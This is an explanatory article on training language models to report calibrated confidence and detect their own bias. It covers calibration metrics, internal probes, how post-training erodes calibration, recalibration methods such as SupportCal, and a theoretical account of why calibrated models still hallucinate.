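# Training language models to represent uncertainty and assess their own bias from the start

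## What does it mean for a model to know its uncertainty and its bias?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its answers are sometimes wrong, and sometimes stereotype people or favour one side, but they read just as smoothly as answers without these faults. Researchers therefore try to teach models to give a probability that an answer is right and to report when a text or a decision is biased. Developers usually attempt this after a model has learned most of what it knows. Some researchers want to begin earlier, while the model is still learning from raw text.

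A model "knows" its uncertainty, in a modest and testable sense, if some signal it produces is higher where the model tends to be right and lower where it tends to be wrong. The signal could be a percentage in its answer or a probability inside the network. A model also knows its uncertainty in this sense if it declines to answer more often where it would tend to be wrong. Likewise, a model would know its bias if its reports of bias matched what people find when they check its texts and choices.

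### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. As *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for programming, describes it, the model begins with random parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and learns from a huge body of unlabelled text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows:

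loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

A probability of 0.5 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

Developers often continue training the base model to predict next tokens on a narrower selection of text, such as code or mathematics. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) distinguishes midtraining, which keeps some general text, from continued pretraining, which typically drops it, but adds that in practice the two differ mainly in degree. In a broad sense, continued pretraining covers both, since it means any further next-token training of a base model before it is trained to follow instructions.

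Everything after that is post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows a typical sequence in rerunning the later stages for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage is fine-tuning on examples, which uses cross-entropy again, but only on the tokens of the assistant's replies. The second is direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The last is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one. Training then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely, with a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

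Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, illustrates the relative size of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, then another 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter version, these base stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took about 9 days.

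None of these objectives has a term for stated confidence. The pretraining loss at least depends on the probabilities the model assigns, but in RLVR a correct answer earns the full reward whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

### Measuring a confidence

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that checking this requires only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer. Researchers compute several measures from these.

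- Expected calibration error (ECE): sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size.
- Brier score: the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

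Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% on five of them and gets four right. It states 60% on the other five and gets two right. Then

ECE = 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81; at 60% the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36:

Brier = (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225

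Pairing each of six right answers with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

Suppose the model gives the same ten answers but states 60% confidence, its overall accuracy, in each one. It is then perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But the stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

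| Confidence stated on the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The uninformative model has a better ECE than the first model but the worst Brier score. The model in the bottom row ranks the answers in the same order as the first model and corrects only the probabilities, so its AUROC is the same. Some researchers also use the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability.

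Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst groups the answers. A wide group can include both overconfident and underconfident answers, whose errors cancel out. All of these measures also need each answer to be clearly right or wrong. For an essay or a piece of advice, nobody has settled what "right" means or what the confidence should refer to.

### Where uncertainty shows

A model can spread its probability over several next tokens because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because many continuations are acceptable (aleatoric uncertainty). *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability there lacks knowledge, and more training can reduce its uncertainty.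 If the text is only "Vänern is", many continuations are acceptable, and no amount of training would leave only one.

To test whether the difference shows up in a model's internal activations, Ahdritz and colleagues took tokens on which a small model was unsure and ran a much larger model on the same text. Where the larger model was sure, they counted the small model's uncertainty as lack of knowledge. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the small model's activations alone. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.9, and above 0.8 when trained on Wikipedia articles and tested on other material such as code. The labels are rough because the larger model also lacks some knowledge, and the simplest version of the test left out borderline tokens.

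The most direct signal of uncertainty is the probability of the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of 0.35, so researchers often correct for length. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that even the corrected figure mixes uncertainty about meaning with variety of wording, and cannot by itself separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

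Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had a model answer the same question ten times and grouped answers that entail each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then computed the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log p. One of their questions asks which protein the drug sotorasib targets. If six of ten samples named KRAS G12C (correct) and four named KRAS G12D, the entropy would be 0.67; if all ten agreed, it would be 0. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, all now older models, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over the raw wording. It fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which happens when the training text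 contains the mistake.

Internal activations can help with those errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for signals from the model's output, though it finds no such advantage in general. Probes also fail on some kinds of question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia, using activations recorded after the question and before any word of the answer. It predicted success on other factual questions better than the models' stated confidence did, but it was close to chance on school mathematics problems.

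Users see only what a model writes, and its verbalised confidence is a loose guide to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and, on eight classification tasks, compared the ratings with the probability each model had put on its chosen option. The correlation across individual answers averaged 0.135. The internal probability is not a fully reliable measure either, so the correlation shows how well the two signals agree, not how accurate either one is. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a related finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction inside a model that tracks accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction behind its verbalised confidence.

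A model can also express uncertainty by abstaining. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models a thousand four-option questions, recorded their confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect roughly ten times that of the alternatives they tried, such as the question's topic. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the activations directly. Pushing the activations towards the pattern of high-confidence questions made the model abstain less often, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more often. This causal evidence is slightly weakened because they identified high-confidence questions by the gap between the model's best answer and the abstain option, so the pattern may include an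 inclination to abstain. They also left a fifth model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so a usable signal inside a model evidently does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

### Social bias and decision bias

Social bias is a model's tendency to stereotype, demean or favour a group or a political side in its text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list forms ranging from slurs to the sidelining of dialects. They give the example of translation into German, where "the engineer" may become the masculine *der Ingenieur* by default. In one English-German corpus, that form was 75 times as common as the feminine.

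A model shows decision bias when its choice is influenced by a factor that should not count or that the model does not disclose. Kumaran and colleagues found a mild case when they ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same questions and its accuracy and confidence varied with the order of the answer options. A factor can be both improper and undisclosed, as when an applicant's ethnicity lowers a credit score and the model's explanation mentions only income.

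Assessing either kind of bias, like estimating confidence, requires the model to model itself. Two models may answer the same question, one correctly and one wrongly, so the appropriate confidence differs between them. Two models may also pick the same job applicant, one for her experience and the other because her CV came first, so accurate explanations of their choices would have to differ. Training labels for confidence and bias therefore have to come from observing the particular model and cannot be copied from elsewhere.

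The resemblance ends at the answer key. For a factual question there usually is one. For social bias, Yang and colleagues offer a formula under which a model f is fair between groups A and B if

E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))]

where X_A and X_B are prompts about each group and S is a score for the reply, such as how friendly it is. They call this just one possible definition. The result depends on what S measures and on which prompts count as equivalent, and fairness principles can also contradict one another. Under one principle in the literature they survey, a neutral word like "engineer" should go equally with men and women. Under another, the model should reproduce the proportions of a reference body of text. If that text resembles the translation corpus, no model can do both.

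Decision bias is partly a question of fact. An experimenter can swap the two CVs, run the model again and see whether the choice changes. But whether a factor such as an employment gap should count is a matter of judgement.

### What "from the start" can mean

Training a model to represent uncertainty or assess its bias "from the start" most strictly means beginning with the first training steps. The parameters are then close to random and the model has no answers to be confident about, so this can only mean that some special text or objective is present from step one. A looser reading is that the training runs throughout pretraining. The loosest places it in continued pretraining, after the base model exists and before post-training. The line between continued pretraining and post-training is not sharp, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning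 into Olmo 3's midtraining.

An experiment on all of pretraining costs far more than one on a later stage. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the initial pretraining run took about 44 days and midtraining about a day and a half. Evidence on the strictest reading is therefore hard to find, and the existing evidence on timing concerns other skills. Liu and colleagues introduced code at different points in the pretraining of small models, of up to a billion parameters, and concluded that adding more code late in training cannot make up for leaving it out early. That lends some support to an early start, but they measured how well the models predicted text, and calibration may behave differently.

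Much of the idea's appeal comes from a worry about how chatbots affect people's beliefs. In *Science* in 2023, Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation argued that people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable, a tendency that appears even in young children. Human speakers signal doubt with "I think", pauses and corrections, but a chatbot's fluent text lacks these cues. People also tend to consult a chatbot when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to persuasion. Once they have an answer, they become less curious, and a later correction has less effect. Kidd and Birhane apply similar reasoning to stereotypes, which users absorb through repeated exposure.

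They also wrote that generative models have "no uncertainty representations", a claim that work on probes and abstention has made hard to defend. The psychological argument does not depend on that claim, because users can respond only to uncertainty expressed in the text. That argument supports getting confidence and bias right before release, but post-training also happens before release. The case for pretraining therefore needs a separate reason, that what a model learns early works better or lasts longer.

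## How well calibrated is a model after pretraining, and does it stay so?

After pretraining, a base model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, although nobody trained it for calibration. Later training often undoes part of this calibration. This matters to the case for starting early, because developers may need to add uncertainty during pretraining less than they need to preserve it afterwards.

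### Why next-token training favours calibration

Cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a token follows a certain kind of context a fraction q of the time, and the model gives it probability p there. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the average loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p = q. If q is 0.6, a model that assigns 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673. Assigning 0.7 raises the loss to 0.696, and 0.9 raises it to 0.984. Training therefore pushes p towards the true frequency, provided the model can distinguish this kind of context from others and is later given similar text.

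In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues say there is strong evidence that base models are calibrated about the next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the next token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format.

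Kadavath and colleagues then extended the idea to open questions. The model first writes an answer, then judges whether it is true or false, so a single token again expresses the whole judgement. The probability the model gives to "true" is called P(True). P(True) gave encouraging results on a wide range of tasks, and better ones when the model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. The team also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before any answer was proposed. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

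### From tokens to meanings

Calibrated token probabilities do not guarantee calibrated answers, because token probabilities also depend on wording. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The".

Averages can also hide errors on the tokens that matter. A model might give each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 70%, where 900 are ordinary prose and 100 determine a factual claim. If it is right on 640 of the ordinary tokens and 60 of the factual ones, its overall accuracy is 70% and it looks perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by ten percentage points on the factual tokens.

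Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measure confidence over meanings. As with semantic entropy, they sample many answers to each question, here 50, and group them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence, and the model counts as right if that group matches the correct answer. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. The definition matches an earlier one from *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*.

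Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretraining should produce this kind of calibration by considering a model that lacks it. Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it has 70% semantic confidence. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most likely answer until they total 60%, and scaling up the probabilities of everything else. By the formula above, the loss per question would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss.

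The rest of the argument is less secure. It depends on pretraining finding any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its own answers will be distributed. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it must lower the probability of every opening that leads to one. It needs to know only which answers it is likely to give, not which one is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions of these two steps and rely on experiments to support the full argument.

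The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at primary-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed form of expected calibration error (ECE).

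Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered at once. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. The pattern broke under chain-of-thought reasoning and after post-training, as three models of the Qwen3 family show on the competition-level problems:

| Calibration error | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
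| Base model, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base model, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The low errors in the top rows mean that the base models' answers vary about as much as their accuracy warrants, not that the models are good at this mathematics. An error near 0.95 is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer every time and is almost always wrong. That is an extreme case, because the post-trained models had to answer hard problems without working them out. When asked for only a word or phrase, Qwen models in particular tended to reason anyway. Nakkiran and colleagues discarded the long replies to that request, so those scores cover only the replies that remained.

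Chain-of-thought reasoning makes base models underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the same answer and the rest vary, semantic confidence is 60%, yet on GSM8K the most common answer is almost always right. The theory predicts that calibration can fail here because a model cannot predict the result of a calculation it has not yet done. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to immediately give the answers the model would have reached. Where the add-on was hard to train, the base model tended to be badly calibrated. The hard cases were chain-of-thought reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences.

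This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The study tested semantic confidence, which requires many samples per question and which users of an ordinary chatbot never see. It did not test verbalised confidence. The theory also requires questions that resemble the pretraining text, so poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which draws on common misconceptions, would not contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. And calibration does not prevent falsehoods, since a calibrated model is still wrong on four in ten of the answers to which it assigns 60% confidence.

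### What the activations encode after pretraining

A base model's internal activations also carry information about whether it will be right. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) used 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, science, mathematics and programming. They marked each of a model's answers as right or wrong, then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the mark from the activations. They kept the model's parameters fixed, so the information the probes used was already in the activations.

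For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes classified between 58% and 76% of answers correctly, depending on the dataset, averaging about 69%. Llama 3.2 1B, with an eighth of the parameters, averaged 67%. These figures are for the best layer on each dataset, which inflates them somewhat. Cohen and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 50%, which is fair only where right and wrong answers are about equally common.

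More surprisingly, they found that the signal differs from one dataset to another. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the directions for different datasets were mostly nearly perpendicular. A probe that worked on one dataset often performed near chance on others. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues similarly found that probes trained on trivia fail on mathematics. Probes trained on one mathematics dataset, however, usually worked on the other mathematics datasets. Pretraining apparently produces several partial signals of uncertainty, so a developer who wants one confidence measure that works across subjects would have to combine them.

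Cohen and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of followed instructions, strengthens the internal signal. Their accuracy figures only partly support this, since the average rises from 69% to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B but stays at 72% for Qwen3 14B. Instruction tuning can therefore leave the signal intact even if it harms the calibration of what the model writes.

### How calibration changes during training

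Studies that follow calibration from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next paint a darker picture. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, trained GPT-2 models, small by current standards, for 3,000 steps on a collection of Wikipedia articles, with five random starts. To measure confidence, he used the distance of the next-token distribution from a uniform one:

D(p ‖ u) = log V − H(p)

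Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H(p) is the entropy of the model's prediction. The value is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the model concentrates its probability.

Average confidence rose from 9.471 in the first half of training to 9.523 in most of the second half, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058. On news articles, which the models had not trained on, ECE rose from about 0.033 to 0.040. Confidence and ECE then levelled off, and calibration did not recover. All five runs showed the same pattern, and Durai concludes that developers may be releasing models in their least reliable phase.

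The numbers support that conclusion only weakly. An ECE of 0.0058 is still very low, and the increase on Wikipedia text is about a tenth of a percentage point. The error on the news articles is larger, but most of it was already present in the first phase.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) concluded in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* that these models do not learn to become calibrated in training. They varied the difficulty of the dataset, the number of training samples, training steps and adjustable parameters, the size of the model, and whether it was pretrained. As training went on, the models kept growing more confident in their wrong predictions as well as their right ones. They note that this partly contradicts the common views that larger models are better calibrated and that pretraining helps.

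Differences in what each group trained and measured explain most of the conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues. Chen and colleagues followed models as they learned particular tasks from limited datasets, while Nakkiran and colleagues tested finished base models that had learned from vast and varied text. Durai did use next-token training, but with a small model and little text, and he measured calibration on tokens rather than on meanings, as Nakkiran and colleagues did.

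Larger models are not consistently better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found the best calibration in larger models on multiple-choice and true/false questions. But Nakkiran and colleagues, who used a base model's accuracy as a stand-in for its size, found no link between accuracy and semantic calibration.

Two features of the loss also help reconcile the results. First, loss depends both on calibration and on how well a model separates likely tokens from unlikely ones, so it can keep falling while calibration gets a little worse. Second, the penalty for miscalibration grows roughly with the square of the error. If the true frequency is 60%, correcting a stated 70% lowers the loss by 0.023, but correcting a stated 60.6% lowers it by less than 0.0001. Training therefore exerts almost no pressure to correct a drift as small as the one Durai measured on Wikipedia text, but it would exert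 much more to correct a large error of the kind Nakkiran and colleagues looked for in base models.

Calibration also depends on when training stops. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that developers of language models watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training while accuracy improves, even if held-out loss is rising, and many of their models end up overconfident. By this account, training with cross-entropy does not ensure calibration if it continues after held-out loss starts to rise.

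### How post-training damages calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B with two versions of it, one fine-tuned on example replies and the other fine-tuned the same way and then trained with direct preference optimisation. The version trained with preference optimisation was markedly miscalibrated, while the version that was only fine-tuned stayed closer to the base model. This fits the theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses cross-entropy and preference optimisation does not. In the first version of the paper, the researchers attributed the damage to reinforcement learning, but in their abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference they attributed it to instruction-tuning procedures more broadly.

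One cause is people's preference for confident replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models give higher scores to confident replies. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that human annotators also prefer them.

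Training can greatly amplify a mild preference of this kind. Suppose annotators see two equally correct replies, one confident and one hedged, and pick the confident one 60% of the time. A standard reward model that fits these choices gives the confident reply an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The usual training objective weighs reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At its optimum, the odds of the confident reply grow by a factor of

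exp(reward advantage / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, a plausible setting, the factor is about 58. A model that previously chose evenly between the two replies would give the confident one more than 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Actual training may not reach that optimum, but it shifts the model toward the confident reply.

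Reward also affects the answers themselves, even if nobody cares about tone. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these match each answer's true chance of being right. Sampling in these proportions earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, while always giving the first answer earns 0.60. Training for reward therefore favours a model that always gives the first answer. That model is right 60% of the time, so by the semantic measure it is overconfident by 40 points. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards creates the same incentive, and researchers have measured the resulting damage to calibration. Gruber, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models*, also find current models systematically overconfident, using numerical representations of the meaning of their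 answers.

Fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy also harms calibration if it goes on too long. Each training example is labeled with a single correct answer, so a model that already gives that answer a probability of 0.90 can still reduce its loss from 0.105 to 0.010 by raising the probability to 0.99. The model's confidence on new questions keeps rising along with its confidence on the training examples, even though its accuracy on new questions may have stopped improving.

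### Using an early checkpoint as an anchor

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, observed this pattern in both image and text models. When they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a standard set of small pictures, ECE was lowest at epoch 60 (60 passes through the training data). It then rose until epoch 200, while accuracy improved only marginally. ECE also reached its minimum early when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

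Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the model from around the point of best calibration and uses it to restrain later training. The new loss has three parts:

loss = cross-entropy + α · D(early prediction ‖ current prediction) + β · D(prototype prediction ‖ current prediction)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and α and β set the strength of each term. The α term penalises the model for moving away from the early copy's probabilities. Suppose there are two options and the early copy gave the correct one 70%. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes that probability towards 100%. With α at 1 and no β term, training pushes it only to 85%, halfway between the label and the early prediction. If the early copy gave the correct option 99%, the halfway point is 99.5%, so the α term mainly affects examples the early copy was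 unsure about.

The β term uses the early copy's activations. Xie and colleagues compute a prototype for each possible answer by averaging the activations of the training examples with that answer, giving more weight to examples the early copy did well on. An example's target is confident if the example lies close to one prototype and spread out if it lies between several.

Xie and colleagues report better calibration than competing methods across eight models, including two Llama models and one Qwen model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Some of the competing methods also calibrate well. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, ordinary training of ResNet-50 gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.092 at 76.8% accuracy. Focal loss, an older method that discourages very confident predictions, reduced the ECE to 0.018 but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

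EUA-Cal shows a way to stop later training from eroding calibration that a language model already has. It does not show that uncertainty has to go into pretraining, because "early" for language models means early in fine-tuning, after pretraining has finished. Choosing the right checkpoint requires labelled validation data, and the language experiments covered only questions with a fixed list of options.

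### Using the base model to correct its successor

A developer can also use the base model itself as the reference. A base model is usually better calibrated than the post-trained model derived from it, so Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, adjust the post-trained model's confidence to resemble the base model's. They do this without labels showing which answers are right.

The adjustment is a single number, the temperature τ. A model computes a score for each option and converts the scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides the scores first:

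calibrated probabilities = softmax(z / τ)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At τ = 3, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 73% to 27%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model gives the same answers with different confidence.

Choosing τ to bring the two models' distributions as close together as possible can make the post-trained model underconfident. When the models prefer different answers to a question and the base model gives little probability to the post-trained model's choice, a single temperature can close the gap only by flattening the post-trained model's distributions on all questions. An earlier method, DACA, avoids this by using only the questions on which the two models agree, but this discards a lot of data. Across the models that Luo and colleagues examined, the median rate of disagreement was 29% on MedMCQA, a set of medical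 entrance-exam questions, and 47% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems.

SupportCal keeps the questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree but gives them less weight. Suppose the post-trained model chooses B, but the base model gives B 30% and its own top answer 40%. The base model's support for B is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. The method computes the same ratio for one to four other base models of similar size and averages the results. If that average is 0.60, the question gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.60, or 0.45. Questions on which the base and post-trained models agree keep a weight of 1.

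Luo and colleagues chose the temperature on 30% of the questions, tested it on the other 70% and repeated this with five random splits. They used 12 post-trained models on MedMCQA and seven on MathQA. The average ECE was as follows:

| Method | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.319 | 0.264 |
| Asking the model for its confidence | 0.383 | 0.522 |
| Asking five times and combining the replies | 0.297 | 0.413 |
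| Averaging over different orders of the options (CAPE) | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| DACA | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| SupportCal | 0.051 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the base model, which DACA already does. SupportCal's weighting adds a smaller gain. It beat DACA on all 12 models on MedMCQA, but on judging the sentiment of tweets it only reduced the average error from DACA's 0.166 to 0.151. For Yi-1.5-34B on MedMCQA, averaging over option orders did better than SupportCal, with an error of 0.046 against 0.103.

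The table also supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that verbalised confidence is a poor guide to internal confidence. Asking a model how sure it was gave the largest errors on both datasets.

SupportCal's weights compare probabilities option by option, so it needs a fixed set of options, which an essay doesn't have. It also needs access to the matching base model, which outsiders often lack. Tan and colleagues' BaseCal, also from 2026, is a step towards handling free text. In one version, the base model re-evaluates what the post-trained model has written. In the other, a small added component learns to convert the post-trained model's internal activations into a calibration signal, again without labels for correctness.

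## Why does a calibrated model still state falsehoods?

Suppose a base model knows nothing about a stranger's birthday. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, it is perfectly calibrated. But to write an answer it has to pick one date, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees only "4 March", with no sign that the model gave every other date the same probability.

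Researchers call such plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues) argues that pretraining encourages them even if the training text contains no errors. The paper was published in *Nature* in April 2026, and three of its four contributors have worked at OpenAI. Half of it covers benchmarks that reward guessing, and the other half presents a theory of pretraining. The theory suggests that developers can gain only so much by improving the training text.

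### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues connect generating text with a simpler task, answering the question "is this output valid?" Their argument runs as follows.

1. Divide all plausible outputs into valid ones, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Assume that the training text contains only valid outputs.
3. Build a test in which half the items come from the training text and the other half are errors picked at random from E.
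4. Turn the language model into a classifier. If the model gives an output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the classifier calls it valid. Otherwise it calls it an error.
5. Count how often the classifier is wrong. This is the misclassification rate.

Theorem 1 then sets a minimum for the model's error rate, the probability that it produces an error when it generates text:

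error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of the model's outputs above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

As an invented example, suppose the misclassification rate is 0.15, the ratio is 1/364 (one right date for every 364 wrong ones) and the gap is 0.02. The bound is then 2 × 0.15 − 1/364 − 0.02, or about 0.28, so at least about 28% of what the model generates is false.

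The proof treats outputs above and below the threshold separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. The invented numbers fit a model that accepts no false statements but rejects 30% of the true ones, which make up half the test. So 30% of the training text lies below the threshold, and with a gap of 0.02 the model must put at least 28% of its own probability there. There is only one true statement for every 364 errors, and each one below the threshold gets a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together they account for at most 0.3%, and the rest goes to errors.

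The gap δ should be small after pretraining, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for semantic calibration. If there were a gap, a flexible enough model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities to close it. The slope of the loss under that rescaling equals δ up to sign, so δ is zero at a minimum of the loss. This is a weak form of calibration, because a model that had learned nothing and gave every output the same probability would also satisfy it.

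The theorem is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, notes that spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow. Other errors occur because the model is too simple for the task. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so after "She lost it and was completely out of", it has no basis for choosing "her mind" over "his mind". If the same sentence beginning with "He" is equally common, the model errs at least half the time. A better model can fix that kind of mistake, but it still can't deduce a birthday that its training text never mentions.

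### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a model will face such a gap in its knowledge, one can use a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removed one mention at random, the remaining text would have a 20% chance of lacking that birthday. By the same logic, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern birthdays that the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

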